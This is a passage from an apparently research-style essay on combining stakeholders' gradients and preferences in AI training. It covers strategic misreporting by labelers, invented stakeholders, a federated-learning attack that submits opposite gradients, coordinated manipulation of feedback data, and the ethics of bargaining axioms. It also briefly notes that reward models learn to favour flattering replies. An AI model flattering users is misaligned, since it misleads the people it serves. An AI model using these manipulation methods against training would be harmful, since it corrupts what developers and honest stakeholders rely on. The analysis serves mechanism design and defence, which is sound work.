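These figures assume that the developer rescales every update to length 1. Standard MGDA takes shorter steps when the gradients are short, so extreme understatement gains a stakeholder less than honesty would. Without rescaling, A gains 0.57 by reporting honestly, 1.00 by reporting a length of 1, and only 0.27 by reporting 0.1.

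### Lies about direction

Nash-MTL is unaffected by the lengths of the reported gradients, but with two stakeholders its update lies halfway between their directions. A can therefore pull the update towards its true gradient by turning its reported gradient further away from B's. If A turns its report by 50 degrees, the angle between the update and A's true gradient falls from 60 degrees to 35. As the turn approaches 60 degrees, A's gain approaches 3.46, the most it can get without harming B.

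A can't do better than that while B is honest. To first order, non-conflicting rules such as Nash-MTL, MGDA and UPGrad never harm a stakeholder who reports its true gradient, whatever the others report. Averaging can harm honest stakeholders even to first order.

A stakeholder that turns its reported gradient too far can hurt itself. Beyond 60 degrees, the smaller angle between the two reports is on the other side, so the update jumps to that side. If A turns its gradient by 70 degrees, it loses 3.63.

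If A and B each turn their reported gradients by 29 degrees, the lies offset each other and both gain as much as they would by reporting honestly. At 30 degrees each, the reports are exactly opposite, and training stops although both stakeholders could have gained. As long as the two turns add up to less than 60 degrees, each stakeholder would gain by turning a little further, so both have a reason to move towards the point where training stops.

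### False stakeholders

A can also report its own gradient honestly and invent a stakeholder as an ally. In the last row of the table, this false stakeholder has a gradient of length 1, at 170 degrees to B's. Under MGDA and Nash-MTL, this helps A about as much as its best lies about its own gradient. MGDA ignores exact copies of a stakeholder, but that doesn't protect against an invented one with a different gradient.

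If the false gradient is exactly opposite to B's, averaging cancels the two and follows A's gradient alone, while MGDA and Nash-MTL stop updating the model. A rule that never harms anyone therefore gives every reporter a veto, including a stakeholder who likes the model as it is and wants to prevent changes.

Hu and colleagues tested such an attack on their unified framework. They used federated learning, in which users' devices compute updates from their own data and send them to a central server. Ten clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. At every step, an attacker picked one client at random and submitted the opposite of its gradient, plus a little noise.

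| Method | Accuracy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| No attack | 54.1% |
| MGDA | 21.1% |
| Nash-MTL, rescaled | 43.3% |
| UPGrad, rescaled | 51.1% |
| DualProj, rescaled | 51.5% |
| Capped MGDA, cap of 0.1 | 51.5% |

MGDA gave nearly half the weight to each of the two opposite gradients, so they almost cancelled and the steps became tiny. Capped MGDA uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients in which no weight exceeds a fixed limit. Smaller caps worked better in this test. But with only ten clients and one attacker, a cap of 0.1 forces the weights to be nearly equal, so the best version of capped MGDA was close to plain averaging, which the comparison didn't include.

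A cap also weakens the protection of honest stakeholders. In the running example, MGDA gives B six sevenths of the weight, and any cap below two thirds leaves B worse off than before the step. A stakeholder may need a large weight because its gradient really is short or because somebody is manipulating the result, and the rule can't distinguish the two cases.

### When everybody lies

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies what happens under the Nash solution when all the parties misreport their utilities. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarizes the result for the case in which everyone knows how the others rank the outcomes but not how their utility rises from one outcome to the next. Each party then does best to claim the least concave utility function it can, whatever the others claim. A concave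 function rises more and more slowly, which in this theory represents aversion to risk, and the Nash solution gives less to a more risk-averse party.

Suppose two people divide a cake using the Nash solution. The first person's utility is the square root of their share, and the second's is equal to their share. The first person gets one third, but would get half by reporting a linear utility like the second person's. When both can report only concave or linear utilities, both report linear ones and split the cake equally, whatever their true utilities are.

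A stakeholder can gain by reporting an increasing transformation of its loss in a Nash bargain over final losses, but not in a single Nash-MTL step, which ignores such transformations. For example, suppose two stakeholders have losses x² and (x − 1)², with disagreement losses of 1. Honest reports give x = 0.5. If the first stakeholder reports x instead of x², the outcome moves to about 0.42, closer to its ideal of 0. If the second stakeholder responds by reporting 1 − x, the outcome returns to 0.5.

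With several goods, people can also lie about which goods they prefer. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied two people who report utility functions to a bargaining rule and may lie. Sobel proved that any division they could reach by buying goods at market prices with equal incomes, given their true utilities, is also an equilibrium outcome of this reporting game, meaning neither person could gain by changing their report alone. The result holds for a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. If people lie well enough, the choice between these two rules may matter less than their axioms suggest.

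A shared model is more like a public good, which everyone uses at the same level, than like goods that people divide. Kıbrıs extended the theory to public goods and to more than two people. Under certain assumptions about true preferences, the equilibria in which everyone claims a linear utility are efficient. In these equilibria, each person pays an individual price for the public good, and at those prices everyone wants the same amount of it. Without those assumptions, an equilibrium can be inefficient even with two people. The result also requires a private good that people can use as payment, and groups that share a model usually have no such way to compensate one another.

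### Labelers who lie in RLHF

In RLHF, people compare answers instead of reporting gradients or utility functions. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether labelers can gain by comparing answers according to false preferences. It assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the labeler chooses which weights to base the comparisons on.

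MaxMin-RLHF and the utilitarian version of Zhong and colleagues' method, both designed for diverse feedback, are provably not strategyproof. The same lie works against both. Suppose answer a has 0.5 units of each of two features, and answer b has 0.75 units of the first and none of the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, and so values a at 0.5 and b at 0.75.

For the utilitarian method, suppose labeler 2 cares only about the second feature. Answer a has a total reward of 1 and b has 0.75, so the model gives a. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, their reported reward for a falls to zero. The total for a drops to 0.5 while the total for b stays at 0.75, so the model gives b, which labeler 1 prefers.

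For MaxMin-RLHF, suppose labeler 2 gives both features a weight of one half. When both labelers are honest, the smaller of the two rewards is 0.5 for a and 0.375 for b. Labeler 1's lie reduces the smaller reward for a to zero, so the model again switches to b. In both cases, labeler 1 makes their reported preferences less similar to the other labeler's, as A did under Nash-MTL.

### How one labeler can ruin the result

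The liar's gain can be tiny compared with the damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example with three features, to which we add numbers. Ten labelers care only about the first feature, each with a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about the second, with a weight of 1. Answer a has almost one unit of the first feature. Answer b has 0.01 units of the second and almost one unit of the third, which nobody cares about.

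If everyone is honest, the utilitarian method chooses a, for a total reward of about 1, and the eleventh labeler gets nothing. By pretending to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, this labeler can make b win very narrowly. The labeler then gains 0.01, and the total true reward falls to 0.01.

The example depends on one labeler being able to claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. If the developer rescaled every labeler's weights to the same overall size, this lie would fail because the ten honest labelers would outweigh the liar. Rescaling wouldn't prevent the first lie, however, which works by changing the direction of the reported preferences.

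### The cost of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, with k labelers, the total reward of any strategyproof method can be as low as 1/k of the best possible total, even with unlimited data.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature, and each voter becomes a labeler. A labeler's first choice is worth 1, their second choice slightly less than 1, and every other answer almost nothing. A strategyproof RLHF method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule.

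The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem severely restricts such rules. If at least three candidates can win and voters may have any ranking, the only strategyproof rules without randomness are dictatorships, which always elect one fixed voter's favourite. Otherwise at most two candidates can ever win. Both possibilities can go badly:

- *A dictator.* Suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The rule picks the dictator's favourite, for a total reward of about 1. The other candidate would have brought a total of almost k.
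- *Two possible winners.* Suppose all the voters rank both of these candidates below their first two choices. Whichever of the two wins, the total reward is close to zero.

Randomness doesn't remove the limit. Allan Gibbard showed in 1978 that a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules with only two possible winners. Suppose each of k labelers has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. That second choice can have a total value of almost k, while the favourite of a randomly chosen dictator has a total value of about 1.

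These are worst cases, and a random dictatorship does well when people largely agree. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as the main example of a strategyproof mechanism for alignment. To apply it to gradients, the developer could pick one stakeholder at random at each step and follow that stakeholder's gradient for a fixed distance. The chosen stakeholder then has no reason to lie about that step. In the running example, A's expected gain is 1.00 and B's is 0.25. On average, the parameters move in the same direction as under Nash-MTL but half as far.

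Even if honest reporting is a stakeholder's best strategy in each step, it may not be over a whole run. A stakeholder whose ideal the model has nearly reached might report a gradient that overshoots it, to offset the other stakeholder's next turn in advance. Each step can also harm whoever isn't chosen.

### The pessimistic median

Strategyproof rules can do better if preferences have a suitable structure. In the example with losses x² and (x − 1)², averaging puts x halfway between the reported ideals of 0 and 1. If the first stakeholder claims an ideal of −1, training ends at 0, that stakeholder's true ideal. Taking the median prevents this. With ideals of 0, 0.4 and 1, the median is 0.4. The first stakeholder can claim any ideal below 0.4 without changing the result, and a claim above 0.4 would move it further from 0.

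Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to many features at once in a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that best explain a labeler's choices.) It works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature separately, considering every value within the margins of error.
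3. Choose the policy, or way of answering, that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The method requires that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently within fixed limits, so that more of one feature never requires less of another. The best policy for any set of weights then gives each feature its highest level if its weight is positive and its lowest if its weight is negative. Only the signs of the weights matter, so the median amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A stakeholder who lies about a sign can only move that feature in the direction they don't want.

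With perfectly known weights, the method is exactly strategyproof. Real estimates contain errors, which can change the sign of a median and create an occasional reason to lie. The possible gain from lying is at most proportional to

κ√(d/n),

apart from logarithmic terms, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. The factor κ is small if the labeler's comparisons cover everything that any available policy might do. Labelers can't influence κ, because the developer chooses which answers they compare. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

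A second bound limits how far the method's total reward can fall short of the best policy's, and it shrinks as both the number of labelers and the number of comparisons per labeler grow. The proof assumes that the median weight is close to the average weight when there are many labelers. This is reasonable if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not if a majority mildly wants something that a minority strongly opposes. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it a weight of −4. The median is 1 and the average is −1, however many labelers take part. The method then gives the majority what it wants, although total reward would be higher without the feature. The minority loses because the vote ignores intensity, which is also why exaggeration fails.

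Gradient updates don't satisfy the assumption of independent features. Because the developer limits the total length of the update, a larger change to one parameter leaves less room for changes to the others. A developer could instead limit each parameter's change separately and let a majority of stakeholders decide whether that parameter rises or falls. This would be strategyproof for a single small step with an odd number of stakeholders. But a minority that disagreed with the majority on every parameter would lose every vote.

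### Normalization

Rescaling every reported gradient to length 1 removes the reward for lying about length. *FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020) combines this rescaling with MGDA and a limit on how far each user's weight may depart from a preset value. In the paper's experiments, a single dishonest user inflated its loss by adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a constant.

The first attack used census data in which people with a PhD were the under-represented group, and added a constant to that group's loss. Training that minimized the highest loss then performed little better than training on the PhD group's data alone. FedMGDA+ was unaffected because added constants don't change MGDA's updates. The second attack, on CIFAR-10, multiplied the loss and affected every method that didn't rescale gradients.

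Neither attack changed the direction of a gradient, so the experiments don't show that normalization protects against the subtler lie of changing it. Medians of gradients have weaknesses too. Hu and colleagues note in the FedMGDA+ paper that attackers in earlier studies had evaded defences based on coordinate-wise and geometric medians by submitting carefully optimized updates.

### Payments and wasted gains

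A developer could also discourage lying by charging labelers for the effects of their reports. Several proposals for RLHF adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges people for the losses that their reports impose on others. In the first example with answers a and b, labeler 1's lie raised their reward from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowered labeler 2's by 0.5. Charging labeler 1 that 0.5 would leave them with 0.25, less than the 0.5 they would get by reporting honestly.

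Payments require measuring rewards in money. People with more money could then have more influence over the model, because they can afford to pay more for the same change. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, so they looked for a method without them.

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, found a way to do without payments by throwing away part of what people would have received. Their mechanism divides goods among people in three steps:

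1. Find the Nash solution for the reported utilities.
2. For each person i, find the Nash solution that the others would reach without i.
3. Let i keep only a fraction of their share, equal to the product of the others' utilities in the first solution divided by the product of their utilities in the second.

After this reduction, person i's utility is the product of everyone's utilities in the first solution, divided by a number that i can't influence. When i reports honestly, the Nash solution maximizes that product, so i can't gain by lying. This holds for utilities that double when a person's share of every good doubles.

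Suppose two people divide a cake. Each would get half in the Nash solution, but all of it if the other were absent. The fraction is therefore one half, so each person receives a quarter of the cake and the mechanism discards the other half. With any number of equally weighted people, everyone gets at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the utility they would have in the Nash solution. Cole and colleagues also proved that no truthful mechanism can guarantee everyone more than three quarters of that utility with two people, or more than half when the number of people is unlimited.

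The mechanism doesn't carry over directly to a shared model. Withholding a slice of cake from one person doesn't affect anyone else, but shrinking an update reduces the gains of every stakeholder who benefits from it.

### From gradients to comparisons

Ordinary labelers have less room to manipulate than these gradient examples suggest. They can't multiply a gradient by ten with one click, but they can exaggerate a preference by answering more consistently, because the usual model of comparisons infers the strength of a preference from its consistency. If a labeler values one answer one unit more than another, the model predicts that they will choose it 73% of the time. By choosing it 99% of the time, they make the difference look 4.6 times as large. Random answers make the difference look smaller, so a group could use them to understate its preferences under MGDA.

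Stakeholders can also lie about direction, and the lie can be simple. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, annotators can have a reason to misreport because standard RLHF combines their preferences much as a Borda count does. In a Borda count with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If two of the first three people claim to prefer C to B, B drops to 5 points and A wins. In RLHF, those two people would only need to answer falsely when comparing B with C.

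To lie successfully, however, a labeler needs a good idea of the other labelers' preferences, the developer's method and the comparisons still to come. If the labeler misjudges any of these, the lie can backfire, as A's did when it turned its gradient too far. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that labelers can gain by lying but don't document any who have done so. Paid contractors may also care little about how the finished model behaves.

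Carelessness and unstable opinions may currently be bigger problems than deliberate false reports. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Such inconsistency makes deliberate lies harder to detect, since a strategic labeler can look like a confused one. The result also suggests that many verdicts are close enough for a small, well-organized group to reverse.

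The risk probably grows when the developer collects comparisons from the model's users, who have a stake in its answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that most work on incentives for annotators assumes contracted professionals, and proposes filtering and weighting data from unvetted users by its estimated quality. An organization that supplies a whole dataset for its members would have even more room to misreport, because it could coordinate thousands of answers and test false ones on an open-weight model before submitting them.

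## Which axioms can be defended for pluralistic alignment

None of the main bargaining rules is strategyproof, meaning that stakeholders can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, so a developer has to choose between the rules by their other properties. Nash and his successors proposed their axioms for people who negotiate on their own behalf. But in training, a developer applies them to people who may never learn that a bargain took place, so each axiom needs a moral defence.

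### Pareto optimality

If a developer rejects Pareto optimality, a training step may leave out an improvement that some stakeholders want and nobody opposes, which seems to serve no one. But a group gains whenever its loss falls, and that loss reflects whatever its members preferred when they compared answers, including malicious preferences. If one group's loss falls when the model insults another group, an update that spreads insults can be Pareto optimal, because removing the insults would raise the first group's loss. John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports averaging, wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy or malice from the social total. A developer can do the same by screening the data before computing gradients, but the standards for screening have to come from outside the axioms.

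Even harmless preferences can be a poor guide to what is good for people. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives the example of a smoker who prefers to keep smoking although stopping would be better overall. Flattery by language models may be a similar case. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that users annoyed by an answer tend to prefer a reply that gives in, and that reward models learn to favour such replies. An update that made the model flatter everybody could therefore lower every group's loss.

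Mongin's main objection concerns spurious unanimity, in which people agree for incompatible reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to bring so much trade that the country's backward way of life will disappear. The others value that way of life and expect too little traffic to threaten it. Mongin argues that this shared wish gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge.

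Something similar could happen when two groups rate a model's answers about religion. Suppose both prefer more detailed answers, but for opposite reasons. The first group wants people to become more religious and thinks there is an 80% chance that detailed answers will have this effect. The second wants people to become less religious and thinks there is an 80% chance that detailed answers will do that instead. If each group values the outcome it wants at 1 and the other at −1, each expects a gain of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Averaging, MGDA and Nash-MTL would all make the change, although one group is bound to be disappointed.

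Mongin is also unconvinced by the proposal to respect unanimous preferences only when people agree on the probabilities and on which outcomes are better, because even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn with very few white balls, put it back, and see only their own draw. Both say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so an observer who hears both can conclude that the total is two, which is even. Annotators who work separately can be in the same position if each knows something the others don't.

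Pareto optimality also assumes that people can rank all the options. Some people may find two answers so different that neither is better, yet they aren't equally good. Philosophers often state the Pareto principle as favouring a change that is better for somebody and "not worse" for anyone else. Hedden's *Parity and Pareto* shows that when options are incomparable in this way, this version leads to cycles, in which each option is better than the next and the last is better than the first. A loss function hides the problem because it gives every answer a number, and any two numbers can be compared.

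This is a reason to keep factual disputes out of the bargain, but not to forgo improvements that people want on reflection. If two groups disagree about whether a treatment works, the developer should look at the evidence instead of searching for an efficient compromise between their beliefs.

### Symmetry between people or between groups

Symmetry rules out favouring a group because it is listed first, and few people would defend a rule that did so. But symmetry doesn't determine who the stakeholders are. If a group of a million people and a group of a thousand count equally, each member of the smaller group has a thousand times as much influence as each member of the larger one.

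Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, address the similar problem of a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as players in a Nash bargain, which maximizes the product of the theories' gains, each raised to the power of the person's credence, or degree of belief, in that theory. Splitting a theory into two identical copies and dividing the credence between them leaves this product unchanged. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version in which each theory gets a share of the person's resources proportional to its credence.

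Population weights have the same advantage for groups. A developer who gives every group one vote must also defend how the groups were defined, so equal standing for people is easier to justify.

Sometimes a group as a whole has something to lose. A small language community might reasonably ask for more than its share of influence if a model would teach its children a distorted version of their language. But giving all groups equal weight would also give that community extra influence over questions unrelated to its language. Guaranteeing a minimum quality in the language would address the concern more directly.

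### Scale invariance and what is at stake

Scale invariance keeps arbitrary units from affecting the result and removes the incentive to inflate a loss. Gupta and colleagues add that fitting numerical utilities to people's comparisons, as in RLHF, can distort those utilities by more than a change of units.

But scale invariance also discards differences in how much is at stake for each group. Suppose A's gradient is four times as long as B's because A's members rely on the model for medical advice, while B's members want fewer bullet points. Nash-MTL gives the medical request no more influence than the one about bullet points. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that judging what is just requires comparing how well off people are, and a scale-invariant rule can't use such comparisons.

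In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) tested people's intuitions about this by asking respondents to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. Some respondents read that both men wanted the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body got 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's got 50, 20, or 9.1 milligrams from each fruit of either kind, depending on the version. Other respondents read that the men differed in taste. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and nothing for avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 or 20 cents a pound for either. Others read that the men differed only in their beliefs about how much of the vitamin each fruit contained.

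The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each division. Smith gets all the avocados in every division except the last.

| Version | Largest sum and product (Jones gets 12 grapefruit) | Kalai-Smorodinsky (Jones gets 8) | Equal benefits | Half of each fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs, Smith gets 50 mg | 2 | 82 | same as Jones gets 8 | 8 |
| Needs, Smith gets 20 mg | 3 | 7 | 82 (Jones gets 4) | 4 |
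| Needs, Smith gets 9.1 mg | 12 | 6 | 38 (Jones gets 2) | 17 |
| Tastes, Smith pays 50 cents | 35 | 28 | same as Jones gets 8 | 9 |
| Tastes, Smith pays 20 cents | 47 | 28 | 6 (Jones gets 4) | 12 |
| Beliefs, Smith expects 50 mg | 7 | 51 | same as Jones gets 8 | 34 |

The first two rows differ only in that Smith gets 60% less from each fruit. A scale-invariant rule would leave the division unchanged, but most respondents gave Smith more fruit to compensate. When Smith got only 9.1 milligrams, though, just 38% still insisted on equal benefits. With tastes, only 6% compensated Smith for the lower price. The Nash solution, with no fruit for anyone as the disagreement point, matched responses poorly for needs and well for tastes, though respondents may have chosen the Nash division for tastes because it also gives the largest sum.

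In the last row, a third of respondents gave each man half of each fruit, even though both men would rather trade some grapefruit for avocados. The men would agree to the trade only because they disagree about the vitamin, and by Jones's own beliefs, it would leave Smith with less of the vitamin. These respondents seem not to have found this spurious unanimity compelling.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel also devised a second question about needs, with the same attainable pairs of benefits as the first. Only 37% chose equal benefits, compared with 82% on the first question. A rule that depends only on gains must give the same answer to both. Most respondents were young Israelis applying to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980, but two groups of economists gave almost the same answers to the first question.

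Scale invariance is easiest to defend when losses reflect tastes, such as a preferred tone or length, and nobody can compare one stakeholder's units with another's. It's a poor choice when the losses measure needs in a common unit, such as the share of medical questions that the model answers wrongly.

Even a scale-invariant rule can take into account how much each stakeholder cares about one issue compared with another, as long as both issues are in the same bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who has equal credence in two moral theories. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a budget on preventing human extinction or on helping local homeless people. The first theory slightly favours killing one person and strongly favours preventing extinction. The second strongly favours letting two die and slightly favours helping the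 homeless.

If Jenny settles both questions together, the Nash solution is to let two people die and spend the money on preventing extinction, which each theory values at 9 on a scale from −10 to 10. If she settles them separately, the theories are directly opposed on each question, so the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which gives both theories an expected value of 0. The farmers and nurses who shared a model missed mutual gains for the same reason when each batch covered only one subject.

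Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem because nobody can put all their decisions into a single bargain. They also object that the Nash solution can treat splitting a charity budget between two causes as no better than tossing a coin to decide which cause gets all of it. They tentatively prefer putting the theories on a common scale and maximizing the credence-weighted sum of their values, which is closer to averaging.

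### Independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity

Another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt supports independence of irrelevant alternatives. Abdullah has to choose a charity project. One moral theory counts the interests of all sentient animals, and the other counts only humans. The table shows each project's value under each theory.

| Project | All animals count | Only humans count |
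|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Testing random chemicals on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the theories, divides each theory's values by the range between its best and worst projects, and adds them up. If only the first three projects are available, eradicating the disease wins. Adding the rat experiments, which he would never fund, increases the first theory's range from 10 to 70, so cash for poor communities wins instead.

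The Nash solution satisfies the independence axiom only if the disagreement point is fixed. If Abdullah uses each theory's value for its worst available project as the disagreement point, the rat experiments change the Nash solution from the disease project to cash too. This can't happen in a single training step because the disagreement point is always a zero update.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with individual monotonicity, which protects a group from losing when the model becomes able to serve it better. Averaging gradients lacks this protection. Suppose A's and B's gradients point in opposite directions and have lengths of 1.5 and 1. The average points along A's gradient, so an update of length 1 gains A 1.50 and loses B 1.00. The developer then unfreezes a parameter that affects only A's loss, with a slope of 0.5. An update of the same length now moves equally along A's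 old gradient and the new parameter, and A's gain falls to 1.41.

A utilitarian could reply that B's loss also falls, to 0.71, so the total improves. A's complaint is stronger if A's members supplied the data that made the improvement possible. If they gain less as a result, they have a reason to withhold their data next time.

For a single step, Nash-MTL satisfies both axioms but doesn't maximize total utility. In this example, it can't help either stakeholder until the developer unfreezes the parameter. After that, A gains 0.25 and B gains 0.16.

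Strong monotonicity is harder to defend. It requires that A never gain less when the model becomes able to do more for B. But A's earlier gain may have been large partly because the model could do so little for B, and A has no obvious claim to keep that advantage.

### Protection from harm as a veto

A rule that harms nobody in any step gives each group some assurance that further training won't make the model worse for that group. This matters most for groups too small or too poor to make a developer listen to their complaints.

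A strict no-harm rule protects existing advantages as well as vulnerable people. Suppose a model misunderstands 20% of questions in a minority dialect and 5% in the standard language, and an update would change these rates to 10% and 5.1%. The rule forbids this update, so standard-language speakers keep an advantage that may come only from having more training data. Pareto optimality doesn't require rejecting the update, because an update can be Pareto optimal even if it slightly hurts one group.

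Developers could protect particular interests instead of requiring that no stakeholder's loss rise above its current level. For example, they could promise that no update will push any group's rate of misunderstood questions above 10%. This would allow the dialect update but rule out one that made the model useless for a minority. Developers would have to choose which interests to protect and where to set the limits, but using the current model's losses as the limits is also a choice.

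### Should morality reward bargaining power?

A no-harm rule favours stakeholders who do well under the current model, and bargaining solutions favour those who would do well without a deal. Suppose two people can divide 10 units of gain. If neither gets anything without a deal, the Nash solution gives them 5 each. If the first person would have 4 units anyway, the split becomes 7 and 3. If the first person can also make the second lose 2 units when talks fail, the split becomes 8 and 2, so the Nash solution rewards the ability to hurt somebody.

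John Rawls held that a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that accumulate in any society (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen made a similar point about unemployed workers, who may accept terrible wages because the alternative is starvation. Their agreement may help predict the wage, but it doesn't make the wage just.

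Harsanyi defended Nash's solution as an account of how rational people bargain. In ethics, he instead asked what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone, and so had no bargaining power to use.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that morality should come from a bargain, and that self-interested people have a reason to accept moral constraints only if they do better with them than without any agreement. His solution minimizes the largest proportional concession, which is the share of their best possible gain that a person gives up. For gradient updates, this is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) applied to unit gradients, provided that a stakeholder's best possible gain can come from an update that harms others.

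Gauthier held that nobody may start the bargain with benefits obtained by making others worse off, though advantages that come from talent still count. In one of his stories, masters free their slaves in the expectation that the former slaves will go on serving them voluntarily, but the former slaves have no reason to do so once the coercion has ended.

In *Natural Justice* (2005), Ken Binmore explains fairness as a product of evolution that helps people coordinate. He argues that because no outside power enforces a society's most basic rules, people behind a veil of ignorance would settle on a proportional division of gains, measured from the status quo. Social evolution determines how one person's gain compares with another's. Over enough time, these comparisons come to reflect bargaining power, and the result approaches the Nash solution.

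In Binmore's theory, people behind the veil agree on a utilitarian outcome if an outside party can enforce it, as the developer can in a training run. Enforcement also makes Gauthier's concern about compliance less important, unless groups can withdraw their data or take their business elsewhere. A company may want to offer more to customers who have good alternatives, but speakers of a small language that no other model supports would then get less because they have no alternative. Rawls wanted to eliminate this kind of bargaining power.

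*Justice as Optimific Bargaining* tries to answer Rawls while keeping the Nash solution. It proposes treating disagreement points as rights and setting them as high as possible, which would equalize bargaining power. A developer could similarly decide what quality of service each group is entitled to, then use bargaining only to choose among improvements beyond that. The moral justification for the result would then depend largely on which entitlements the developer chose.

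### Choosing a principle for AI without knowing one's position

Rawls thought that people who didn't know their place in society would give priority to the worst off, while Harsanyi thought they would maximize the average. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested this in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for bonus payments, although the other three members were actually bots. Some positions had many more trees than others. The participant decided whether an AI assistant would help the most disadvantaged or maximize the group's harvest by helping those who already had the most.

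In half the conditions, participants did not learn their position until after they chose. Not knowing it multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst off by 2.6 in the second study, which had 890 participants, and by 2.2 in the third, where 891 participants controlled characters in a real-time game. The effect was not statistically significant in the study where the options were labeled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", so descriptions of the principles may have mattered.

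After the harvest, participants learned of a new position and said which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the worst off, 66% of those who hadn't known their position repeated that choice even when the other principle would have benefited them more, compared with 30% of those who had known it. Among participants who had chosen to maximize the harvest, 29% of those behind the veil and 33% of the others repeated their choice when it no longer benefited them.

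The results favour Rawls over Harsanyi, but fear of ending up at the bottom, the reason Rawls's critics would expect, doesn't seem to explain most of the effect. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51.2%. However, participants who mentioned fairness may have been justifying a choice they made for other reasons.

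For training, these findings support helping the group with the highest loss more than they support MGDA, which considers only improvements. Participants couldn't choose a Nash solution or a guaranteed minimum, although Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier experiments found support for principles that combine a minimum with maximizing the total. Everyone in the experiment wanted trees, which are easy to count, so the results don't show how people would settle a conflict between a group that wants blunt answers and one that wants tactful ones.

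### Rules and circumstances

The table compares the rules for a single full-length step. All of them satisfy symmetry and Pareto optimality, and none satisfies strong monotonicity. "Two" means the property holds with two stakeholders but can fail, or is unproven, with more. For individual monotonicity, a stakeholder's best attainable gain may come from an update that harms others.

| Rule | Scale invariance | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Individual monotonicity | Harms nobody |
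|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | No | Yes | No | No |
| DualProj | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of unit gradients (one-step DiBS-MTL) | Yes | Two | Two | Two |
| MGDA | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MGDA on unit gradients | Yes | Two | Yes | Yes |
| Nash-MTL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FairGrad, α = 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UPGrad | No | No | Two | Yes |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | No | No | No | No |

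Nash-MTL has all four properties, but it isn't the best rule for every purpose. Scale invariance is a drawback when the developer can compare stakeholders' needs, and harming nobody is a drawback when the current model is unfair.

Nash-MTL with population weights suits groups whose tastes differ and whose losses have no common unit. It works best with mixed batches and a starting model that doesn't already favour one group. When some objectives are so badly scaled that Nash-MTL's solver might fail, the sum of unit gradients is a simpler substitute. With three or more groups, however, this sum can harm one of them.

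Averaging is easier to defend when the losses measure something comparable, such as errors that do people about the same harm. A developer who starts from an unfair model may need averaging, or another rule that permits some harm, to move away from the status quo. Since averaging can sacrifice a small group entirely, the developer should combine it with a minimum standard for each group.

If the losses measure urgent needs in a common unit, the experiments support giving priority to the group with the highest loss. The fruit survey suggests relaxing that priority when small improvements for one group would leave the others much worse off. MGDA fits a narrower case where the groups start out about equally well served and have been promised equal improvements.

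DualProj and UPGrad suit an update to a model that people already depend on, if the developer has promised not to make the model worse for anyone and gradient lengths are meaningful. DualProj is better if the total gain matters most, and UPGrad is better if the developer wants to share the gains more widely.
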